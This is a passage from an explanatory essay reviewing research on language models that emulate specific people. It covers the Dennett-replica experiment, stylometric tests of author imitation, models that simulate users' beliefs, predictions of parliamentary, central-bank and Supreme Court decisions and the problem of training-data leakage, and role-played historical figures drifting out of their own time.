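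I would be wary of giving the model too much credit for its winning answer. It gave four inconsistent answers to the question. In one, it wrote that Brooks's group was building the right kind of machine, and in another, that it didn't know of anybody working on the project. Giving both answers does not seem very faithful to Dennett's work. The experts picked the reply that best matched his books, but a user without their knowledge might have received any of the four.

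### A body of work that spans a changing mind

Schwitzgebel describes a digital replica as a snapshot of a person's output, or an average of it over time. If a philosopher defends a claim in nine essays and retracts it in a tenth, a model that reproduces the balance of the text will produce a defense of the claim about nine times in ten, although the philosopher would now reject it every time. One of the Dennett model's answers on free will is a good example of a snapshot. It describes Dennett as working on a book called *Freedom Evolves* that will appear next year, which was true in 2002.

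The obvious remedy is to give recent writing more weight, as a reader suggested to Schwitzgebel. The reader also suggested dating everything in the training text so that the model could interpret each passage in the context of its time. Schwitzgebel thought giving recent work more weight should be possible, but warned that relying too heavily on a small body of text can produce strange or unstable results. Dennett wrote so much that his last decade of work alone might have been enough, but for most people the choice is between a large record that is partly out of date and a current one that is too small.

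Telling a model the date may not help much. In the pandemic survey described earlier, models recognized the dates they were given but mostly predicted the same answers regardless. Zhang and Ma think this is partly because models learn from text written at many different times and risk averaging over it unless the training represents time explicitly. They recommend taking models whose training data stops at a known date and testing them on what people said afterwards. For an emulated philosopher, this would mean training on everything up to, say, 2010 and asking about positions the philosopher took up later.

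Such a test would be hard to pass, because old text, however it is weighted, does not contain a change of mind that the person has not yet written down. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) makes a similar point about models that impersonate whole communities, such as physicists. It describes language models as mainly retrospective and suggests that retrieval and further fine-tuning could shorten the delay before new views appear in their output. This would help, but both methods still depend on someone having recorded the new view.

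The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman offered Schwitzgebel a more ambitious answer. If Dennett changed his mind by thinking further, a model would have to question itself to do the same. Schwitzgebel found this plausible. In Dennett's terms, GPT-3 was neither a "Popperian" reasoner, which learns by testing hypotheses, nor a "Gregorian" one, which can build and use tools for thinking. A Gregorian model that was free to develop might have arrived at Dennett's later view by itself. But it might equally have arrived at a view Dennett would never have held, and if he had not yet considered the question, there would be nothing to check the model's answer against.

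### How far a replica should go beyond the text

Schwitzgebel returned to the robot question because of a talk by his student Bhavya Sharma, who had built a replica of him called e-Schwitz. Sharma argued that replicas face a trade-off between fidelity to what the person wrote and novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote. Dennett discussed using his own model roughly that way, to find quotations, but most users want a replica to combine ideas or answer questions that the author never took up. With too much novelty, the replies become random or generic and stop resembling anyone in particular.

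Sharma compares the problem to recommending restaurants. A good program finds new places that resemble those you like. One that only suggests your usual places is useless, and so is one that picks at random. You could also adjust how far the suggestions depart from your usual choices. If you mostly eat Mexican and Indian food, a low setting will find you more of both, while a higher one might suggest a Thai restaurant that people with similar tastes rate highly.

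The comparison is helpful, but it conflates fidelity to Dennett's books with fidelity to Dennett himself. His answer about robots was new compared with his books, but it was perfectly faithful to him because he wrote it. The model's answer was close to the books and, at least on Schwitzgebel's reading, wrong about what Dennett thought. Making the model more faithful to the books would have made this error more likely. A historian who wants to know what Dennett argued in the 1980s should prefer the model's answer, but someone who wanted his advice in 2022 should prefer Dennett's own.

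It also isn't obvious that any single setting corresponds to the dial. The closest one in GPT-3 was sampling randomness, and reducing it had mostly made the pilot models more repetitive and evasive. Staying close to what someone thought seems to require knowing which of their views bear on a new question, and a setting that favors probable words can't provide that knowledge.

### Being mistaken for Dennett

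Schwitzgebel stressed from the start that the experiment was not a Turing test. The experts read single short replies, and he had no doubt that they would soon have recognized the machine if they could have talked to it at length. A follow-up question would have exposed the conflict between the two answers about Brooks. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* reports that he suggested a better test, an extended discussion between the model and someone who knows how chatbots work and where they tend to fail.

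Short replies also leave out most of what makes a philosopher worth consulting. Two sentences can state a position or make a joke, but they have no room for an argument with several steps or a reply to the best objection. If an expert mistakes such a reply for Dennett's, that shows the model can state a position he might have held, in plausible but unremarkable prose. Looking back, Schwitzgebel thought the model had captured the content of Dennett's views better than his style, and that it lacked his wit.

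A judge can also be fooled by an answer that Dennett would have rejected. Before running the quiz, Strasser and colleagues noted that experts' predictions of what an author would say may differ from the author's own, so a model could seem right even to experts without representing the author's views. An expert may also correctly reject a reply as not Dennett's because it lacks a joke, even though Dennett would have agreed with every word.

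Dennett told Vice that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or got his views plainly wrong, and that he would readily endorse a few of the best. His verdict is more favorable than the experts' ratings suggest. It is also better evidence in one respect, because it concerns whether he agreed with the answers, which only he could settle, rather than whether they resembled his own. But it is an overall impression given to a journalist, and he knew which answers were the machine's.

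In the same article, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz described how he and his colleagues asked GPT-3 to explain why someone chose the front or back seat of a car. People usually sit in the front of a friend's car and the back of a taxi, but the model offered explanations such as the passenger's height. This mistake is obvious, but Scheutz would have no way of telling whether a reply was made up if he didn't already know the answer. Experts could check the replies in the Dennett quiz because his views on those questions were well known. An emulation would be most valuable on questions the person never addressed, where even the experts would be guessing.

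The experiment also lacked a human imitator. If a few of Dennett's former students had written answers in his manner, how often they fooled the experts would have shown how hard the task was. Wellyanto and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with groups of three friends. One friend pretended to be another in a text chat, and the third tried to tell them apart. The third friend was right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Short exchanges may reveal too little about a person for anyone to be sure who is writing. In that case, some of the experts' difficulty in identifying Dennett's answers came from the format, and a competent graduate student might have fooled them as often as the model did.

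### What newer models would change

No published study appears to have repeated the Dennett experiment with a newer model. The makers of later philosopher chatbots have relied on more informal checks. For example, Ghose (2025), in *Is that what I think like?*, tried out an authorized Peter Singer chatbot with Singer and colleagues. Several studies, however, repeat parts of the Dennett design.

A newer model would probably imitate Dennett's style much better. Fine-tuned models have already beaten trained human writers at imitating well-known authors, as described earlier. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) suggests this is because fine-tuning removes the clichés and overly ornamental language that experts had used to recognize machine writing. Bland prose helped give the Dennett model away, so experts today would likely lose one of their best clues. However, the fine-tuned models only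 had to beat other imitators, which is easier than passing for the author.

Longer conversation exposes weaknesses that a polished paragraph can hide. In one part of Wellyanto and colleagues' study, a language model impersonated one of the authors, and friends who had known him for years complained that it overdid his habits. It used too many emojis, and it opened a chat with one of his favorite expressions, which he usually saved for the end. One friend called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, which seemed suspicious because the real author would have pushed back. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to stay on topic. Failing to push back would be a serious flaw in an imitation of a philosopher, and a quiz made of single answers could not reveal it.

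The evidence on opinions is less encouraging. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt tested seven newer models on the views of 277 professional philosophers and found that the models understated the disagreements among the philosophers. The study was a survey and didn't test whether the models could pass for anyone, and they had not been fine-tuned on a philosopher's complete works, as the Dennett model had. But it suggests that a model that writes more convincingly could still attribute the profession's typical views to an individual philosopher. Researchers could check for this by repeating the Dennett experiment with a living philosopher, who would say whether they endorse each reply before learning which model or human imitator wrote it.

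## Writing style and the judgment beneath it

Schwitzgebel thought the Dennett model had captured Dennett's views better than his style. That was one reader's impression, but researchers can also measure style statistically, a practice called stylometry. It grew out of attempts to tell authors apart, and forensic linguists have applied it to text messages that criminals sent in their victims' names. Researchers can use the same methods to test a language model's imitation of a person.

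### How stylometry compares two texts

Stylometry starts by turning each text into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. In the simplest methods, each number is a count. Suppose we count only the words "but" and "however". One essay uses them 4 and 3 times, a longer essay uses them 8 and 6 times, and a third never uses "but" and uses "however" 5 times. Their vectors are (4, 3), (8, 6) and (0, 5). A common measure of how far apart two vectors are is the cosine distance:

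distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

We get a · b by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. We get |a| by squaring each of a's numbers, adding up the squares, and taking the square root. The distance between the first two essays is 0, because they use the two words in the same proportion. The distance between the first and third is 1 − 15/25, or 0.4.

Practical systems measure hundreds of features, such as sentence length and the frequency of common words and punctuation marks. Newer ones use a neural network that learns its own features. It is trained on texts by many known authors to give similar vectors to texts by the same person.

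The distance between two texts is hard to interpret without knowing how much one person's texts usually differ. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara measured this with Amazon product reviews of about 700 words each. They compared 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same person with 2,144 pairs by different people, using vectors from a network trained on Reddit posts. The average distance was 0.20 for same-author pairs and 0.37 for different-author pairs. The two groups overlap because some people write very differently from one review to the next, but a random same-author pair was closer than a random different-author pair about 96% of the time. The cutoff that best separated the groups was 0.2648, and two texts closer than that count as the work of one author.

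### When copying passes for imitation

Gupta and Ishihara then picked the 100 reviewers who wrote most consistently. They tested six models that were available in January 2026. For each reviewer, they gave the model three of that person's reviews (about 2,100 words) and asked for a new one in the same style about a different kind of product. They used two prompts, one with little more than that request and another that listed what to imitate, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. Each model wrote 400 reviews.

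Only Gemini 3 Pro got more than a few percent of its reviews under the cutoff, with 32.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast got 1.5%, and DeepSeek 3.2 and the two versions of GPT 5.2 got none. The models other than Gemini and Claude averaged distances between 0.43 and 0.49, which is further from the target than a stranger's reviews usually are. The detailed prompt made little difference, except to Grok, which did worse with it.

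Gemini succeeded mostly by copying. Gupta and Ishihara measured reuse by splitting sentences into overlapping runs of three words, then dividing the number of runs two sentences share by the number of distinct runs across both. For example, one reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". These sentences share 5 of 10 distinct runs, for a score of 0.5.

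For each author, they took the score of the closest match between a sentence in the samples and one in the imitation. Gemini averaged 0.92 with the simple prompt and 0.90 with the prompt that forbade copying. When they compared one half of a human author's reviews with the other half, the average was 0.33. These scores cover only the closest match for each author, so they don't measure how much of each review Gemini copied. But Gemini also repeated about 700 sentences word for word under each prompt, compared with 58 repeated sentences in the human comparison.

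By the same measure, the other five models repeated the authors less than the authors repeated themselves. People have pet phrases, and a faithful imitation should presumably reuse them about as often as the person does. Forbidding reuse might make a style harder to reproduce. This may explain why Grok's distance from the author grew under the detailed prompt, as its overlap fell from 0.22 to 0.09. But GPT 5.2 Pro's overlap fell just as sharply, and its distance shrank slightly.

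The models also have recognizable styles. Gupta and Ishihara trained a simple word-counting program to sort reviews into seven sources (the six models and people), and it was right 87% of the time. The program's list of most useful words includes several contractions twice, presumably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one, so it may have identified the models partly by their typography.

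Authors were easier to imitate when their own reviews resembled one another, but having an unusual style made no difference. The study used only the most consistent reviewers, so the models would probably do even worse with ordinary ones.

*Catch Me If You Can?* tested how well six language models could imitate everyday writers. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, then wrote its own version from the summary. Authorship programs compared this version with the original and judged that the same person had written both in about 95% to 97% of cases for news articles and emails, 50% to 66% for Reddit posts, and 17% to 21% for blogs.

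Four of the models also wrote texts from the summary alone, without seeing anything by the author. These texts still passed 93% to 94% of the time for news and about 85% for email. The high scores for news therefore can't be due to imitation. More likely, the programs rate two news stories with the same content as similar, whoever wrote them. Gupta and Ishihara avoided this problem by changing the product.

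On blogs, models that saw samples of the author's writing still failed about four times in five, though they did better than models without samples, which passed only 8% to 10% of the time. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten hardly changed the results. Samples on the same topic as the new text made the programs less likely to recognize the author, perhaps because a narrow set of texts shows less of a person's range.

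### Training on an author's complete works

A few pages may be too little text to learn a style from. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model much more, and their readers came to prefer its imitations to human ones. The 28 trained readers, who came from leading American creative-writing programs, also wrote the human imitations. They and three chatbots imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and chatbots worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the passage.

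For 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on all of each author's books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had a model describe what happens in each, and trained GPT-4o to turn the description back into the passage. They left out the passage that GPT-4o would have to imitate in the test.

Readers then saw the author's real passage next to two unlabeled imitations, one by a human and one by a machine, and chose the imitation that was closer in style. In a separate task, they chose the better-written imitation without seeing the original. The readers were the 28 writers, who judged one another's work, and 516 college-educated general readers.

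Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make preferences sound stronger than they were. On style, the ratio for the trained writers was 8.16 in favor of the fine-tuned model. This ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's text by the odds of choosing the human's, so it is roughly the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 8.16 corresponds to picking the model's text about 74% of the time, since (0.74 ÷ 0.26)² is about 8.1. The table converts the odds ratios for the prompted models in the same way.

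| Readers | Question | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The fine-tuned model did better on style for 29 of the 30 authors. The amount of training text made no visible difference, although it ranged from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami. A program for detecting machine-written text flagged 97% of the passages produced by prompting but 3% of those from the fine-tuned model. For the typical author, training the model and generating 100,000 words cost $81.

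General readers are weaker judges of style than these percentages suggest, because they hardly agreed with one another when choosing whether a prompted or a human passage was closer. The trained writers agreed moderately well, so their 74% deserves more weight. But that figure comes from only one passage per author, and the researchers had GPT-4o correct the model's grammar and regenerated any passage that left out part of the outline or copied from the original.

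*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) showed that models fine-tuned on an author's books can reproduce long stretches of published books word for word. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for copying and found little overlap between the passages they used and the originals, so copying is unlikely to explain their result.

Outperforming another imitator is still easier than passing for the author. Gupta and Ishihara's cutoff requires an imitation to be nearly as close to the author's texts as those texts are to one another, and neither study tested a fine-tuned model against it.

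Research on social media suggests that fine-tuning might fail to make a model's writing pass as human. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), fine-tuned models' posts in English and German were more similar to real users' posts than prompted models' posts were on every measure, but classifiers could still tell them from human posts. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) found that some models did best without fine-tuning, when the prompt included a description of the user, examples of their style and relevant past messages. Social media users write much less than novelists do, so fine-tuning may help less with them.

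*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports that when some of the trained writers learned they had preferred the machine's prose, many argued that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. Intention also matters when emulating a person, and here the outline had supplied most of the intention.

### Matching beliefs instead of wording

Suppose a government announces a new policy and someone who opposes it comments sarcastically, "well, what a promising start". A model trained to reproduce this person's comments may learn the cheerful wording but miss the sarcasm. It would then sound like the person while supporting a policy they oppose.

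In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by training a model to work out a person's state of mind before it writes. They divide that state into beliefs, goals, values, emotion, stance on the topic, and communication. Communication here means how someone structures a reply, such as whether they make a claim directly or ask a pointed question. It depends less on wording than stylometric style does.

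HumanLM is built on Qwen3-8b, a small open model. During training, the model received a post and a user's profile, and wrote several guesses about one part of the user's state of mind, such as sympathy for the victims of a fire. A second model compared these guesses with the user's real reply and scored them side by side. Reinforcement learning then improved the guesses by adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model was also trained to write whole replies, which the second model scored in a similar way. In use, HumanLM first reasons about what the person believes and feels, then writes the reply.

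Scoring each part of the state of mind separately shows which part the model needs to change. A single score for the finished reply may not, because a reply that gets someone's sympathy right and their stance wrong can score the same as one that does the reverse.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on real replies from six sources: news comments, book reviews, advice on personal problems, responses to political blogs, emails and conversations with chatbots. The whole collection contains 216,000 replies by 26,000 people. For most sources, the test posts were newer than the training posts. A model from another company scored how well each simulated reply matched the points and attitudes in the real one.

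HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, compared with 9.5 for Qwen3-8b without this training. A version given ordinary fine-tuning to imitate users' replies averaged 6.5. Wu and colleagues read its output and found that it matched people's tone well but wrote too much and often took the opposite side. HumanLM beat the best alternative by an average of 16.3% across the six sources, but its low score means that it missed most of what people expressed.

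This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can come to sound more like people while agreeing with them less. The evidence would be stronger if Wu and colleagues had counted how often the imitator changed sides. The comparison also favors HumanLM, because it was trained for much the same kind of match that the test measured, while the imitator was trained for exact wording.

They also tried HumanLM on 111 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants answered a few questions, which gave the models a profile to work from, and then wrote a reply to a Reddit post. They then saw three simulated replies in random order and rated how similar each was to their own. HumanLM's reply got the highest rating from 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% for Qwen3-8b without the extra training and 27.9% for a version trained only on scores for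 whole replies.

Wu and colleagues report both 55.9% and 68.6% as the share of participants who found HumanLM's reply at least mostly similar to their own. The lower figure is probably correct, because 62 people out of 111 is 55.9% and no whole number out of 111 gives 68.6%.

The participants said HumanLM was more likely to share their stance and their main reasons for it. But they never saw a reply from the model that imitated wording, so the test can't show whether they would have preferred matching beliefs to a matching style. They didn't see another participant's reply either. Many people give similar advice about a family quarrel, so HumanLM may have matched a participant's stance without capturing anything specific to that person.

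### Does a good likeness in style predict the right opinions?

To answer this question, researchers would need to score style and opinion separately for each person, then check whether a model gets opinions right for the same people whose style it imitates well. The judges in some recent studies could supply these scores. In *PsyMemBehav* (2026), the judge compares a simulated comment with the user's real one and scores its stance and style separately, each out of 100. The judge in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) assesses how a reply is written separately from the opinion it contains, and is instructed not to reward polished prose unless the person writes that way. But if the same judge gives both scores, a convincing style may raise the opinion score.

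Du and colleagues labeled each test item by the ability it mainly required and found that the models ranked in nearly the same order on wording, tone, sentence structure, opinion, reasoning and memory. If one model imitates style better than another, it will therefore probably imitate opinions better too. But each person in the test supplied only one item, so we can't tell from these results whether a model that imitates one person's style better than another's also imitates that person's opinions better.

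On average, the models did best on wording and opinion and worst on tone and memory. The paper's conclusion lists unstable opinions among the main weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Wording and tone are both parts of style, so success in one part of style doesn't guarantee success in another.

A correlation between style and opinion might also fade as models improve. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained writers' judgments of style and quality correlated at 0.64 for the prompted models but only 0.39 for the fine-tuned one. Chakrabarty and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning removed clichés that had spoiled both. A weak emulation may likewise combine bland prose with middle-of-the-road opinions and score badly on both. Once training has fixed the prose, a good score for style is weak evidence that the opinions have improved.

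The evidence suggests that how well a model imitates a person's style is a poor guide to how well it reproduces their judgment. Wu and colleagues trained a model to imitate people's wording, and it caught their tone but often reversed their opinions. In Park and colleagues' study, a model given interviews reduced to bullet points predicted people's opinions well, even though the bullet points kept none of the speaker's style.

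One reason is probably that a text contains far more evidence of style than of judgment. Harold Binney, the surveyor on the planning board, shows his style in every grumbling sentence of his column, but he may mention drainage only twice a year. The same may be true of scientists, whose papers often leave out how they chose a problem or why they abandoned an idea.

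## Famous people portrayed from what the model already knows

A name can be enough to set up an emulation of someone famous. Researchers have tested such emulations by asking the public whether they are convincing, by comparing their predictions with decisions on the public record, and by checking whether their answers include facts the person could not have known. Most of these tests add at least a line of biography to the name, and several compare a minimal prompt with one that includes documents, which helps show how much the model had already learned about the person.

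### What the public finds convincing

For *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues collected 520 answers that 112 politicians, journalists and other public figures gave on the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in 2020 and 2021. They then had GPT-4 Turbo impersonate each speaker and answer the same questions. The prompt included the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article and asked for about 200 words in a conversational tone. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers, believing all of them were real.

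People who saw one answer at a time rated the impersonations as more authentic than the real answers. The gap was 0.66 on Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings. The gap shrank to 0.22 when people saw both answers side by side. The impersonations also seemed far more coherent and relevant, probably because the real speakers were improvising.

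Raters thought that about half of the impersonations differed in content from what the person had said, and that only about a third were similar. But similarity in content was barely related to how authentic an impersonation seemed (the correlation was −0.16), so a model could evidently attribute the wrong opinion to a politician without making the public suspicious.

When Herbold and colleagues attributed real answers to randomly chosen speakers, raters found them less authentic than correctly attributed ones, by 0.46 on the same scale. So the raters knew something about what each speaker might say, but not enough to notice when the model got a particular opinion wrong. Like the strangers who ranked one volunteer's messages, they were judging plausibility. To check whether an answer is right, researchers need a record of what the person did.

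### Predicting what public figures decided

Votes and rulings provide that record, but many are easy to predict without knowing anything about the individual. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* covers 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. The models received anonymized speeches from each debate and basic facts about the member, such as age, country and party. The study scored their predictions with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and resembles accuracy but takes more account of whether a model recognizes each type of vote. The best model, Llama3-70B, scored 0.793. Always predicting the most common vote would have scored 0.666, because about 77% of the votes were in favor.

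A smaller model scored 0.681 when given only the member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with all the facts. Nearly all the improvement came from adding the party. The model may have learned how parties vote but little about how their members differ.

In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write tweets about 13 bills as members of Congress, drawing on each member's earlier tweets. They predicted each member's vote from how the members with the most similar simulated tweets had voted on the same bill. The median accuracy was 87%, compared with 62% when they used members' real tweets instead. But the method requires the votes of most members to predict the rest, and on some bills it did worse than assuming that everyone votes with their party.

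In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) tried to predict the decisions of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. They emulated 17 of its 19 members by giving GPT-4o mini a biography of each member and a searchable collection of their public statements. For each past meeting, they gave the emulations the inflation, unemployment and interest rates at the time and asked them about monetary policy. They measured whether the answers were closer to typical arguments for high rates or for low ones, averaged the results into an index, and used it to predict whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates. The table converts their accuracy figures for 2022 to 2025 into numbers of meetings.

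| Method | Correct predictions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Repeat the previous meeting's decision | 25 |
| Index based on all the emulations | 22 |
| Index based on the emulated chair alone | 22 |
| Ask each emulation how it would vote | 17 |
| Always predict no change | 15 |

Predicting that the committee would repeat its previous decision worked best, although this method misses every change of course by definition. The index predicted two of the seven changes, but it never predicted a cut, and the committee made six. Asking the emulations how they would vote, which is the most natural way to use them, was barely better than always predicting no change. The emulated chair alone did as well as the whole emulated committee, so emulating the other members added little.

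Researchers have also tried to predict US Supreme Court decisions. *Blind Judgement* (Hamilton, 2023) trained nine models, each on one justice's opinions, and predicted 96 cases with better-than-random accuracy. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) fine-tuned a model on 15 years of data about the Court. The model correctly predicted 74% of the justices' votes and 82% of the case outcomes in the term that began in October 2024.

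An earlier algorithm correctly predicted 71.9% of votes and 70.2% of decisions from 1816 to 2015, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*. The periods are too different for a close comparison, but progress on individual votes may have been modest. The article also quotes Justice Sotomayor as saying that successful AI predictions show "we're way too predictable". If she is right, the accuracy is partly due to the Court's regular habits.

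### When a correct answer is only a memory

If the result of a past vote was in a model's training text, the model may reproduce it rather than predict it, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model has memorized how a senator voted on 60 bills out of 100 and guesses on the others. It will get about 80 right, but only about 50 of the next 100, because it has to guess on all of them.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, found signs of large-scale leakage. They gave ten recent models the facts and legal question from each of 110 Supreme Court cases, without mentioning any judge. On average, the models' answers matched the Court's ruling 91% of the time, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to recall. This seems right, because these general-purpose models did better than the one Stiglitz had trained specially for the task, even though every case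 had a dissent and so none was one-sided.

Their main test removes this advantage by using each case twice, once for the justice who wrote the Court's opinion and once for the justice who wrote the dissent. The correct answers are opposite, so a model that only recalls the ruling will be right half the time. The model receives a profile of the justice's legal philosophy instead of a name. The profile is based on earlier opinions and covers 14 questions, such as whether the justice follows a law's wording or its purpose.

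With the profiles, the models were right 62% of the time on average, and the best one, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 71%. But the models were right about only 41% of the dissenters, because they still tended to give the Court's answer. Much of the useful information in the profiles may be whether the justice is conservative or liberal. Leaving out the question closest to political ideology reduced the average improvement only from about 12 percentage points to 10, but the other answers may reveal ideology too. A model might also recognize a justice from the profile and recall the vote.

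Leakage can also be indirect. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) warns that a model's training text may include later commentary on a case or later judgments that refer to it. The documents in the prompt can also reveal the answer. Transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings are published five years after the meetings, so an emulation of a past meeting should not have access to transcripts from the five years before it. When Helm and Dassori made each transcript available from the date of its meeting instead of its publication date, accuracy rose from 69% to 75%, a difference of two meetings out of 32.

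The usual remedy is to score only events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. This can change the results a great deal. GPT-4o mini's training data ended in late 2023, and on meetings after that, Helm and Dassori's index did no better than always predicting no change. In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) simulated a committee that got 93.75% of its predictions right for meetings in 2023 and 2024. That result is hard to interpret without this check, because a model trained after those meetings could have learned the outcomes.

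*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) measured the effect of leakage on forecasting questions in general. It ranked models on 208 questions and then on 94 free of leakage, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.53. Claude Opus fell from second to ninth, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from fourteenth to sixth. About half of the 94 questions were new, so some of the change in rank may reflect the choice of questions.

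The European Parliament results are more credible because the developer of the Llama models gives a training cutoff before the first of the 47 votes. According to the study, however, outsiders can't verify such dates, and the training data may include votes on similar proposals. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the Court ruled on those cases. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' performance.

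Waiting for new events is slow, and it is impossible with someone who has died. Researchers could instead test a model on letters or transcripts that became public only after its training cutoff. That would be more convincing than asking a current model what Churchill decided in 1940.

### Staying within the person's own time

A model's knowledge of events after a person's death can also spoil the portrayal. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. The prompt gave only the figure's name and an instruction to play the role. The models were asked about American presidents, including some who took office after the figure's death. When asked about these later presidents, Llama 3.1 8B said it didn't know or declined to answer 18.7% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 9.6% of the time, and the other two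 did so less than 3% of the time.

Sometimes a model's reply began with a claim of ignorance but still gave the answer. When asked about the 46th president, a model playing Marie Curie replied that she would ask her husband, and then that he had told her it was Joe Biden. The reply also got Curie's own life wrong, since Pierre died in 1906, 28 years before she did.

The prompt didn't tell the models to stay within the person's lifetime, and someone who asks Marie Curie about Joe Biden may want an answer. Bai and colleagues accept that either answering or declining could be reasonable. But the two models that sometimes declined had no clear boundary, and declined gradually more often as the questions moved past the year of death. Three of the four models were also less accurate in character, getting about 92% of the questions they answered about presidents right, compared with all of them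 out of character.

A newer benchmark, *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026), suggests that recent models are much better at this, at least on some types of question. It tested six models on 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. It first asked a character whether they knew of something from outside their world, such as a smartphone. In a separate run, it asked a question that assumed this knowledge, such as what the character does when the smartphone's battery dies. The correct choice was "I cannot answer that question". The table shows how often three of the models denied knowing about something in the first run but answered the question about it in the second.

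| Model | Modern objects and ideas | Later people and characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 55.6% |

For example, a model playing Shakespeare might deny having heard of Beth Harmon, the heroine of *The Queen's Gambit*, and then correctly say who taught her chess. Han and colleagues think facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. The wording may also matter, because the smartphone example is about what the character does, while the Beth Harmon example reads like a quiz question, which a model may answer out of character. The benchmark also has some odd classifications, such as counting Rocky Balboa, the film boxer, among the characters from before 1900.

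A model playing a historical figure may reason from modern knowledge even if it never mentions a smartphone. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* using probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play figures such as Charles Darwin and tested it on false claims that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". With a detailed prompt, the model always claimed to be the character, but its internal representation of what was true hardly changed.

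Fine-tuning the model on 300 examples of the character's speech made little difference to the probe results. When Sturgeon and colleagues had this version state one of the old beliefs and then challenged it, the model defended the belief only 14% of the time. When asked a related question, it reasoned from the belief about a third of the time. An emulated Darwin might therefore affirm the aether and then answer the next question using modern physics. This would be a serious problem for a historian who wanted to know how Darwin would have reasoned, and it would be easy to miss in a short conversation.

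### Famous people and minor figures

Gupta and Ishihara suggest in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* that well-known people may be easier to imitate because so much of their writing is public. Most public figures are not that well known, though. When the smaller Llama model received only the names of members of the European Parliament, it mentioned the right political group at least once in its written reasoning for just 150 of the 653 members who belonged to one. Adding basic facts improved its predictions even for those 150. The larger models, however, did slightly worse with a summary of the member's Wikipedia article than with a shorter list of facts.

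Documents also made emulations sound more like particular people. In the study of Congress, a program was least able to tell simulated tweets from real ones when the model had both the member's name and one of the member's old tweets. For 16 of the 100 members tested, telling simulated tweets from real ones was at least as hard as telling apart two sets of the member's own tweets.

Helm and Dassori tested whether a program could tell which of their 17 emulated policymakers had given an answer. When the emulations had only biographies, the program was right 13% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing, and for five members it did worse than guessing. When each prompt also included three relevant statements from the member's record, it was right 48% of the time. Jeffrey Schmid was the easiest to identify, although he had the smallest record, with 83 extracted statements. Jerome Powell, then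 the committee's chair, was among the harder members to identify, although he had almost 10,000. Helm and Dassori suggest this is because the chair and governors usually hold similar positions.

Fame may also make it harder for an emulation to leave things out. In Han and colleagues' study, the models broke character more often in the sets from Spain (59%) and English-speaking countries (50%) than in those from Indonesia (40%) and Korea (39%). Han and colleagues think this may be because the models know more about well-documented figures. However, region is only a rough proxy for fame, and the questions were about later people from the same region as the character.

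Good results are hardest to trust when a language model emulates someone famous, because its training text is more likely to include the decisions and opinions it is being tested on. This leakage is less of a concern with private or little-known people.

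## Simulating 1,052 people from two-hour interviews

The best-known test of emulations of private people is the Stanford-led study by Park and colleagues, who have revised it several times since 2024.

### From the interview to the prompt

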